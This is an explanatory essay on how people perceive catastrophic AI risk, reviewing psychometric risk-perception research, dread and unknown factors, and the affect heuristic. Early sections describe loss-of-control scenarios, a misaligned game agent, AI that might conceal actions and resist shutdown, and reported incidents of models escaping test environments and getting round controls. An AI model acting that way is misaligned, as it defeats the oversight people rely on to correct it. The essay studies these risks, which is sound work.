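# Public risk perception and how to communicate catastrophic AI risk

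## Catastrophic AI risk and the study of perceived risk

Researchers who study risk perception ask which hazards people fear, which they tolerate, and why these judgments often don't match accident statistics. Engineers and psychologists started the field in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when plans for nuclear power and other large technologies met growing public demands for a closer look at their dangers. Researchers have since applied its methods to bird flu, genetically modified food and financial decisions, among other subjects. More recently, they have begun to study catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or by acting on its own.

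### What catastrophic AI risk covers

Misuse is the easier route to picture. Someone who wants to kill many people uses an AI system to do something they could not have done alone, such as produce a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, says that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds such people back.

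Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without any person intending harm. It would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do it. The tendency does not require consciousness or hatred. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent in a game where a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the goal its makers intended, a fault that AI researchers call misalignment. The fault is harmless in a game, but it would matter a great deal in a system that could plan over long periods, conceal what it was doing and resist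 shutdown.

Experts disagree about whether such systems will exist. Some think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI will never reach the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, cites later incidents in which AI models crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. A model got round its controls in one incident, while in others the testers had set up the environment wrongly. These incidents make one part of the scenario less hypothetical, but they fall far short of a system that nobody can switch off.

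Extinction is an outcome that malicious use, loss of control or a mixture of the two could in principle cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, "rogue AIs", competitive races between companies or armies, and poor safety practice inside organisations as sources of danger. A race can push people to hand decisions to machines too early, and a careless laboratory can have an accident. A permanent loss of control might also leave most people alive, so a death toll cannot measure everything that "catastrophic AI risk" covers.

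### Why there is no record to count from

A road safety agency can estimate next year's deaths from those of the past ten years, but nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened. The risk of human extinction could never be estimated from past cases, because nobody would be left to record one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that counts AI incidents reported in the news. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Most involve problems such as deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions. The totals also depend on how much journalists write about AI, so a rise in records does not prove an equal rise in events. Even a perfect count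 of frauds would not give a rate for engineered pandemics or uncontrollable systems, because those would come about in other ways.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues name modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are sceptical because the evidence is indirect. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They hold that one can neither prove nor disprove such futures, only assess how plausible they are, and they want attention to move to how companies and states build and use AI now.

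Their criticism of the papers may well be right, but it is weaker when applied to the subject itself. They searched for papers in September 2024, before much of the present evidence existed, and parts of a scenario can be tested even when the whole cannot. An evaluator can find out whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Such results reduce the uncertainty but don't produce a probability. The lack of a record of deaths is a reason to distrust precise numbers, whether low or high.

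### Hazard, risk and perceived risk

A *hazard* is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Analysts usually multiply the two, and where an activity could end in several ways they add up the products:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i p_i \times c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ is its consequence. If consequences are measured in deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths, meaning the average over a very long run of identical years.

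Two hazards can have the same average annual death toll and still be very different. Suppose hazard A kills about 100 people every year, one at a time, while hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once and otherwise kills no one.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 100 | 0 |
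| Deaths in a typical century | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Chance of a century without a death | practically none | about 99% |

Hazards A and B have the same expected deaths but differ in other ways. Hazard A produces statistics that anyone can use to check the estimate and see whether a new safety rule works. The estimate for Hazard B is hard to check because a long period without a disaster reveals little. If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year, a century would still pass without a disaster nine times out of ten. A society absorbs the losses from A and carries on, whereas B might destroy a city along with the hospitals that would have treated the survivors. People have long disagreed about whether such differences should count in public decisions or whether expected deaths should settle the matter.

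Catastrophic AI risk resembles hazard B, except that its probability is unknown. People estimate it by judgment, with no death records to check their estimates against, and the results depend heavily on who is judging. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) cite forecasts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and at 3% among AI experts. In a world of eight billion people, those forecasts imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths.

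*Perceived risk* is how risky a person judges a hazard to be, whatever its measured death toll or estimated probability. These judgments can differ from the statistics even where the statistics are good. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked Americans to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, with the least risky item set at 10. Nuclear power received an average of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. This is not necessarily a mistake, because although respondents may have had the wrong numbers in mind, they may instead have been thinking about a possible disaster that an annual count leaves out.

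*Risk communication* is the deliberate exchange of information and views about a hazard among those who assess it, those who manage it and those it might harm. Examples include a label on a medicine bottle, a public meeting about a chemical plant and an open letter warning of extinction from AI.

### From accident records to questionnaires

The study of perceived risk began with an attempt to measure acceptable risk without asking people for their opinions. Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know how much danger a society will accept in return for the benefits of a technology. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), he looked for the answer in people's behaviour, an approach called revealed preferences. He argued that if people keep driving, flying and mining at a certain death rate, they find that rate acceptable. He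 assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to predict future preferences.

He estimated the death rate and monetary value of several activities and plotted one against the other. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease to judge how much other risk to accept. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

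Starr hedged these results, but other writers began to treat them almost as laws of behaviour. This led Otway and Cohen (1975) to reanalyse the same data in *Revealed Preferences*, and their results did not support the third-power rule. Starr had based the rule partly on the wages of miners, who earned more where accidents were more frequent, but most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of two dollars an hour, the curve became nearly a straight line. For voluntary activities in general, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit. For involuntary activities it rose with about the sixth power, but that curve rested on three points after they removed natural disasters, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The benefit estimates also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another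 reasonable method gave about $100.

The factor of 1,000 failed along with the curves, because Otway and Cohen's two fitted lines cross and so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risk. The classification was also debatable, since driving counted as involuntary. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept. This weaker claim is the part of Starr's study worth keeping. It is relevant to AI because people can choose not to use a chatbot but cannot avoid living in a world where others build more powerful systems.

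A more basic weakness of revealed preferences is that people choose according to the risks they think they are running, while accident records show the risks they actually ran. Someone who smoked in 1940 was not accepting a known chance of lung cancer. For catastrophic AI risk, the method also has almost no data. There are no deaths to plot, and a person's use of AI at work reveals little about how much extinction risk they would tolerate, since giving it up would leave that risk practically unchanged.

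Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. In *How safe is safe enough?*, they had 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and state what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants mostly thought current risks too high. This directly challenges Starr's method, which treats the risks people live with as the risks they accept. A defender of Starr could answer that people can ask for more safety on a questionnaire without giving up anything for it, as they would have to in life. The researchers acknowledged in their instructions that the task was "difficult, if not impossible" and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns, where one never has all the facts either.

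The same participants also rated each hazard on qualities such as newness and dread, and this part of the study became the model for hundreds of others. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with a more varied group of Americans, people ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order. For AI, the questionnaire has a further advantage over the accident record because people can answer questions about a disaster that has never occurred.

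### Explaining a judgment and deciding what to do about it

The study of perceived risk raises two questions about catastrophic AI risk. The first is what explains the judgments that people, including experts, make about it. The second is what someone who communicates about it may and should do with that knowledge. Answering the first question does not by itself settle the second. For example, if researchers find that people fear AI for reason X, it does not follow that communicators should address X.

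Hilliard and colleagues argue that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk, that films and news coverage add to it, and that better education, civic engagement and risk management could reduce the sense of threat. This explanation may be correct for many people. But to justify reducing the fear, they also have to show that it is excessive, and for this they rely on forecasts of a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction, which they regard as low. Another reader could accept their explanation, regard a 3% chance of extinction as intolerable, and conclude that the public is too calm. Education also might not calm everyone, since some of the researchers who know AI best consider extinction plausible.

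The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. One person may worry about AI because of a film about a robot rebellion, and another may feel safe because a chatbot is polite, but either could be right. Showing that one of them is mistaken requires evidence about AI and a standard for how much risk is too much, neither of which psychology can supply.

Suppose, though, that we had both the evidence and the standard, and they showed that the public's estimate was too low. A frightening film clip might then move people closer to the truth, but only because it scared them. It would also raise the estimates of people who already overestimated the risk, and a company that wanted to calm its customers could use the same psychology to choose a soothing clip. A study can measure how far each clip shifts opinion, but whether anyone should show it depends on how far people are obliged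 to respect one another's reasoning when they try to change each other's minds.

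## Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues studied what shapes people's judgments of risk by looking for patterns in how participants in *How safe is safe enough?* had rated the 30 hazards on newness, dread and seven other qualities. Psychologists call this method the psychometric paradigm. It gave rise to the common explanation that people fear AI because it is new, few people understand it, and nobody seems to be in control of it. Some parts of that explanation have much better support than others.

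### From ratings to a map

Researchers first choose a list of hazards. The choice matters because the results describe how the listed hazards differ, and a list of diseases may give a different pattern from a list of machines. Participants rate every hazard on each quality from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings over all participants. The table below gives these averages for four of the 30 hazards in Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 repeat of the study, in which 75 people gave usable answers.

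| What a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Handguns | Food colouring | Average of all 30 | Loading on dread | Loading on unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Delayed harm | 4.39 | 2.36 | 1.80 | 5.65 | 3.59 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Not known to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.63 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
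| Not known to science | 2.47 | 2.10 | 1.97 | 3.23 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 2.68 | 4.92 | 4.18 | 4.32 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| Old | 3.73 | 5.47 | 5.74 | 4.07 | 5.33 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 6.00 | 4.04 | 2.56 | 3.19 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 5.28 | 4.49 | 4.36 | 2.06 | 2.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 5.57 | 5.53 | 2.60 | 4.16 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

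The last two columns come from a factor analysis, which replaces the nine scales with a few weighted combinations, called factors, that keep most of the differences between hazards. This works because the scales overlap a good deal. For example, people tended to think that those exposed to a new hazard knew little about it, so the scales for newness and knowledge partly measure the same thing. Fox-Glassman and Weber used principal components analysis, which first finds the combination on which the hazards differ most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining differences and is uncorrelated with the first. These two factors accounted for 84% of the variance in the average ratings. A loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor.

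Researchers use their judgment to name a factor based on its loadings. The *dread factor* groups hazards that people see as terrifying, uncontrollable and able to kill many people at once. The *unknown factor* groups hazards that are new, delayed in effect and poorly understood. The factors themselves have also shifted. In the 1978 data, the scale for gut-level dread loaded almost equally on both factors, at 0.67 and 0.60. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues called those factors "technological risk" and "severity".

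To place a hazard on the map, one takes its average on scale $j$, subtracts the average of all 30 hazards and divides by the standard deviation. This gives a standardised rating $z_j$. One then multiplies each $z_j$ by the loading $l_j$ and adds up the nine products:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sum_{j=1}^{9} l_j z_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sum of the squared loadings, which is 3.31 for dread and 4.23 for unknown. Nuclear power is 2.44 points above the average on the scale for gut-level dread. The standard deviation is 0.92, so $z = 2.65$, and multiplying by the loading of 0.90 gives 2.39. The nine products add up to 9.64. Dividing by $\sqrt{3.31}$ gives a dread score of 5.3, the highest of the 30.

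Finally, the researchers check whether a hazard's position predicts how risky people say it is overall. The equation that fitted Fox-Glassman and Weber's data best was:

$$\text{perceived risk} = 35.3 + 4.36 \times \text{dread} - 4.48 \times \text{unknown}$$

| | Dread score | Unknown score | Perceived risk from the equation | Perceived risk from participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 1.5 | 51 | 64 |
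| Commercial aviation | 3.6 | −1.6 | 58 | 34 |
| Handguns | 1.4 | −2.7 | 54 | 77 |
| Food colouring | −1.0 | 4.2 | 12 | 17 |

The two scores explained about 60% of the variance in perceived risk across the 30 hazards. That is a lot for two scores, but some predictions were far off. The equation predicted that flying would seem slightly riskier than handguns, whereas participants rated handguns more than twice as risky.

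The minus sign in front of the unknown score is surprising, because it means that the less people thought was known about a hazard, the lower they rated its risk. The choice of hazards may partly explain this, since the well-known ones include handguns, smoking and police work, while the obscure ones include food colouring and spray cans. A list that included engineered viruses might give the opposite sign. Still, these data don't support the idea that unfamiliarity alone makes a hazard seem riskier.

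### Nuclear power, experts and regulation

*Rating the Risks* compared three groups of laypeople with 15 people who assessed risks professionally. Two of the lay groups, the League of Women Voters and the students, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards. The third, a group of business and professional people called the Active Club, ranked it eighth. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the experts ranked it 20th. The sample of experts was small, but their ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year and had no relation to any of the nine qualities.

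Laypeople rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. They did not rate X-rays this way, although X-rays also expose people to radiation, so radiation alone cannot explain the result. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter gave answers implying at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the next year. Laypeople and experts therefore disagreed about how large a disaster could be as well as how much it should count.

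Slovic placed 81 hazards on a map of this kind and found that dread mattered most. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. This finding is the usual reason for thinking that dread has political consequences.

The link to regulation replicated less well than the map did. In 1978, people wanted larger cuts in risk for the hazards they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating and, on average, found that level acceptable, yet they thought skiing should be 7 to 12 times safer. Probably few Americans want skiing regulated more strictly than guns, so the question may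 have confused people. Either way, anyone who wants to know whether the public favours regulating AI should ask directly rather than infer the answer from a dread score.

### Choice, personal control and institutional control

Studies often merge three ideas that come up when people say that something is "out of control". Voluntariness is whether a person chose to run the risk. Personal control is the person's ability to avoid harm once exposed. Institutional control is the ability of someone responsible, such as a company or a regulator, to prevent the harm. An airline passenger, for example, has chosen to fly and cannot steer the plane, but relies on a pilot and a safety authority who can prevent a crash.

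Two of the nine scales deal with control. On one, respondents rate whether people take on the risk voluntarily, and on the other, how far people can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". None of the scales covers whether a government or a company has the hazard under control.

Voluntariness and personal control often go together. Across the 30 hazards in 2013, the ratings for involuntary exposure and controllability had a correlation of −0.80. But participants rated flying about average for voluntariness and second-lowest for control, and they rated electric power among the least voluntary hazards but close to average for control. In 1978, both qualities loaded heavily on the factor that later writers called "unknown". By 2013, control loaded mainly on dread, while involuntary exposure loaded evenly on dread and "unknown".

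Other studies find that control is separate from both dread and unfamiliarity. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) had 125 laypeople rate 83 hazards to the natural environment on 39 qualities in all. Controllability was one of the six factors they found. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), published in the *Journal of Risk Research*, examined how Americans saw the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences formed one factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists formed another. In two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third.

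Four subjects from public health are too few to say when this happens. A factor analysis of answers about one disease also shows how people differ in their views of that disease, whereas the map of 30 hazards shows how the hazards differ, so the two patterns need not match. But the study does give a reason to measure control separately, which matters for AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found that people felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies were driving. These people lacked influence but believed that somebody was in control, which would not be true in a loss-of-control scenario. A button that lets users switch off a chatbot gives them some personal control, but it neither gives them influence over the development of AI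 nor addresses the risk that everyone loses control of it.

### What averages hide

Critics of the psychometric paradigm object that averaging people's answers makes it seem to explain much more than it does. Suppose risk ratings vary because hazards differ, with a variance of 1, and because people see each hazard differently, with a variance of 3. Differences between hazards then make up a quarter of the variance in individual answers. If a researcher averages the answers of 75 people, the variance from personal differences shrinks to 3/75, or 0.04, and differences between hazards make up 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variance in the averages. A theory about hazards can then seem to explain nearly everything, even though the individual answers haven't changed.

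Lennart Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* gives the same figure and calls higher ones a "statistical illusion". The model may explain only about 15% of the variance in people's demands to have a risk reduced, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. Slovic and his colleagues found a similar drop when they reanalysed their own data. Willis and colleagues report that the correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards when people's ratings of each hazard were averaged, but averaged only 0.19 across people when each hazard was analysed separately.

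Willis and colleagues reply that these critics both stopped averaging and changed the question. The original studies were about why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles, whereas most of the critical studies were about why Anna thinks nuclear power is riskier than Ben does. Researchers can also ask the original question about a single person, by testing whether the hazards Anna dreads are the ones she calls risky. Kraus and Slovic did this in 1988 with 96 participants. Seven qualities explained a median of 94% of the variance in averaged risk judgments, and a median of 69% when the researchers analysed each participant separately. Averaging inflated the result, but by much less than a fall to 20% would suggest.

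The 69% is probably too high. Kraus and Slovic described the hazards by the seven qualities without naming them, so participants had little else to judge by. And with only 32 hazards per person, seven useless predictors would explain about 23% of the variance by chance. But in Willis and colleagues' own data, where 30 people rated 34 named hazards, explanatory power without averaging again fell much less than critics had reported. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also suggests that the classic factors explain even differences between people better than researchers had thought.

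The paradigm explains fairly well why people in general fear one hazard more than another, but it doesn't explain well why some people fear a given hazard more than others do. Much of the public argument about AI is between people who fear the same hazard to different degrees. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. They labelled 29% "Extreme Alarm", 43% "Concerned Pragmatists", 18% "Moderate Skeptics" and 11% "AI Ambivalent". The average American's position on AI therefore describes neither the alarmed group nor the sceptical one.

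The dread scale measures a gut reaction, and someone who is frightened of a hazard may rate it as both dreaded and risky because of that one fear. The correlation between the two ratings therefore doesn't show that dread causes the judgment of risk.

### A thousand risks instead of thirty

Researchers can detect only the qualities they ask about. Sjöberg found that the model improved considerably when he added a factor for how "unnatural" a risk seems, which none of the nine scales measured. Researchers can also map only the hazards they choose, and 30 is a small sample.

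Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings on the nine scales for 1,004 sources of risk, a dataset they call the Basel Risk Norms. Two components again accounted for almost 80% of the variance, but the first explained most of this and correlated at 0.82 with overall risk ratings. The second explained only slightly more of the variance than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not match the unknown factor, since ratings of how new a risk is, and of whether people know about it, were at least as closely tied to the first component as to the second. Describing risk perception as two separate fears, one of the terrible and one of the unknown, therefore looks too simple for a set of risks this large.

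The nine scales alone predicted 81.8% of the variance in average risk ratings for risks that Hussain and colleagues had held back when fitting the model. When they added a model built from free associations, the words that come to people's minds when they see a cue word, the figure rose to 91.0%. The associations seem to contain information about feelings, and about how often people encounter a word, that the nine scales don't capture. These are predictions of averages, so Sjöberg's objection about individuals still applies.

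Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 entries, along with vaccination and nuclear energy. Its rating is hard to interpret because "artificial intelligence" can mean a film recommender, a chatbot or a system that takes over the world, so two people who give it a 5 for dread may be rating different things.

### Where people place AI

Researchers have often assumed, without measuring it, how dreaded, unfamiliar and uncontrollable AI seems to people. Rafe and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but their own nine questions were about other concerns.

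In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on several scales from 1 to 7 (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For each hazard, they averaged five of the ratings into a dread score and four into an unknown score.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
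| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the least known hazard by almost a full point, but it ranked in the middle for dread and was rated the second least risky, well below phishing. If being unknown made a technology seem dangerous, AI should have ranked near the top for risk. The pattern among individuals was similar. People who gave generative AI a higher dread score also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, but the unknown score had almost no relation to perceived risk, at −0.05. Dread accounted for 22% of the variance in perceived risk (0.47 squared), close to Sjöberg's figure.

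Expertise in IT didn't make generative AI seem well understood. Carbone and colleagues found one group of 37 people, 29 of them IT workers, who regarded digital threats as serious but familiar. On the scale for how unknown a hazard seemed, this group rated generative AI 4.07 and every other hazard below 3.

Carbone and colleagues put generative AI in the "high-dread" part of their map, but its score of 4.39 is just above the midpoint of 4. Three of the five ratings behind that score concern control, voluntariness and how many people are exposed. A person could therefore raise the dread score by rating generative AI as widespread and imposed on people, without being afraid of it. The averages cannot show whether this happened. The participants were also rating tools such as ChatGPT, which the questionnaire described as generating text, images and video. The study therefore shows how some Italian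 workers saw chatbots and image generators in 2025, and provides very little evidence about how they would see a system that could escape human control.

Evidence from Japan suggests that for many people the unknown side of AI is a worry in itself. In December 2024, Tanibe (2026) surveyed 1,000 people about how they perceived the risks of developing and using AI (*人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*). Asked about six possible risks, participants agreed most strongly that AI would bring risks nobody had anticipated, ahead of job losses and excessive trust in AI. About 66% expected unanticipated risks. Yet 46% thought the development of AI had more advantages than drawbacks, and only 16% thought the reverse. Participants expected unforeseen risks but still viewed the technology fairly favourably, much as the Italian workers combined a high unknown score with a low rating of overall risk.

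### Familiar chatbots and unfamiliar systems

There is some evidence that daily use makes AI less worrying. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, names familiarity as one of the main influences on perceived risk, along with trust and privacy. In Tanibe's survey, people who felt that AI was close to their own lives were a little less likely to expect unforeseen risks. The link was weak (standardised coefficient −0.11) and may run in either direction, since people who worry less may also use AI more.

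However, "familiarity" can mean several things, such as using a chatbot every day or knowing about science, and they don't all have the same effect. In the same survey, people who answered more basic science questions correctly were *more* likely to expect unforeseen risks (coefficient 0.12). How much people thought they knew about AI made no difference to this worry. Familiarity can also mean having heard the argument that AI might cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before the event, those who already knew the subject well gave much the same estimates of the risk as those who didn't. However, people who go to such an event aren't typical, and a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

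Nuclear power shows that a technology can become better known without becoming less frightening. In 1978 it was an outlier on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest dread score and the second-highest perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that their samples are too small to compare the two years precisely, though a fall this large should be visible even in small samples. If AI followed the same course, people could grow used to chatbots and remain just as afraid of what AI might do on a large scale.

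People may also place chatbots and future systems at different points on the map. They may come to see chatbots as they see electric power, as old and well understood with known faults, while seeing a more powerful successor as new and unpredictable. Or comfort with chatbots may carry over to the successor, because the two share a name and often a manufacturer. Neither the Italian nor the Japanese survey asked people to rate the two separately, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher could test them by giving the same participants descriptions of both, along with separate questions about choice, personal control and institutional control.

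Until people are asked to rate catastrophic AI risk on the scales that make up the dread factor, its position on them can only be inferred from its description. A system that nobody can switch off is uncontrollable by definition. Most people would have no say in whether to run the risk, and it could kill a great many of them at once. If people rated it as described, it would be near nuclear power on most of these scales. The exception is the scale for gut-level dread, which has the highest loading. People can accept that an outcome would be catastrophic, involuntary and fatal and still think about it calmly, so a researcher cannot infer from a description of the hazard whether they will feel afraid.

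## Feelings, vivid examples and very large death tolls

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* distinguishes two basic ways people respond to a hazard. *Risk as analysis* means working through probabilities and consequences, while *risk as feelings* is the fast, instinctive reaction to danger. Research on feelings helps explain why people can accept that a disaster would be enormous and still stay calm about it. It may also help explain why, in recent polling, many American voters say that AI will probably end humanity, yet very few name AI as an important issue.

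### Judging a risk by how one feels about it

Psychologists use the word *affect* for the good or bad feeling that something evokes. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that when people think an activity or technology is risky, they tend to think it has few benefits, and the reverse. This is odd because riskier things probably tend to have greater benefits. A very useful technology may be dangerous or safe, but societies rarely put up with one that is both dangerous and useless.

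The pattern depended on whether people liked the thing overall, which suggests that they use a mental shortcut called the *affect heuristic*. With this shortcut, people judge both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power, for example, by how they feel about it. But people could also arrive at the same answers by calculation. Someone asked how risky vaccines are might subtract the benefits from the risks and report the difference.

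Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to rule this out by giving people less time to calculate. They had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each item, with a clock running down on the screen, and the others had no time limit. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

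This evidence is thin because each group had fewer than 30 students. When the researchers instead correlated each student's own ratings across the items, the average correlations were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The evidence for the inverse pattern itself is much stronger. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 young Swedish adults. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both. It was −0.86 when one group rated only risks and another only benefits, so the pattern cannot come only from people trying to make their two answers agree. Averaging across people again exaggerates the pattern, since the correlation within one person's answers averaged −0.50.

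Finucane and colleagues also tested whether information about a technology's risks changes judgments of its benefits, and vice versa. They gave 213 American students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and didn't mention its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, however, the rating that a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time, and in 45% of those cases the other rating moved as predicted.

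Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The main result held, with one exception. Reading that a technology had large benefits lowered its perceived risk by about 0.6 points, but reading that it had few benefits did not raise it. If the same is true of AI, a company that advertises what its products can do may make them seem safer without mentioning safety, but a critic who calls chatbots useless won't make them seem more dangerous.

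Efendic and colleagues add that neither version of the experiment showed that feelings were responsible. People may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of climate change, notes that researchers usually assume that feelings drive judgments of risk, but that becoming convinced of a danger may also make a person feel bad about it.

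Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, applies the affect heuristic to AI. Wiggins, who writes about investor behaviour, imagines a cheap new kind of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Wiggins thinks most people would turn it down, yet they hear similar odds from some AI researchers and carry on. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI seems like a tool that makes everyday life a little easier. This may partly explain the difference, but readers have to accept the nuclear story's 10% as a premise, whereas many people who hear such a figure for AI don't believe it.

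### Examples that come to mind

People who rely on the *availability heuristic* judge how common or likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone might estimate how common heart attacks are by recalling acquaintances who have had one. Heavy news coverage can also make an event seem more common by making examples easier to recall.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, compared the effects of availability and affect. In the experiment, 143 Americans judged 11 causes of death. For each cause, they tried to recall either two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and sometimes they also saw a picture, such as a photograph of a car crash. Being asked for eight examples raised their estimates of the death toll and had a larger effect than the pictures did. But the pictures changed people's reported feelings by only about one point on a 100-point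 scale, so the experiment was a weak test of affect. In 63% of cases, participants couldn't think of any examples.

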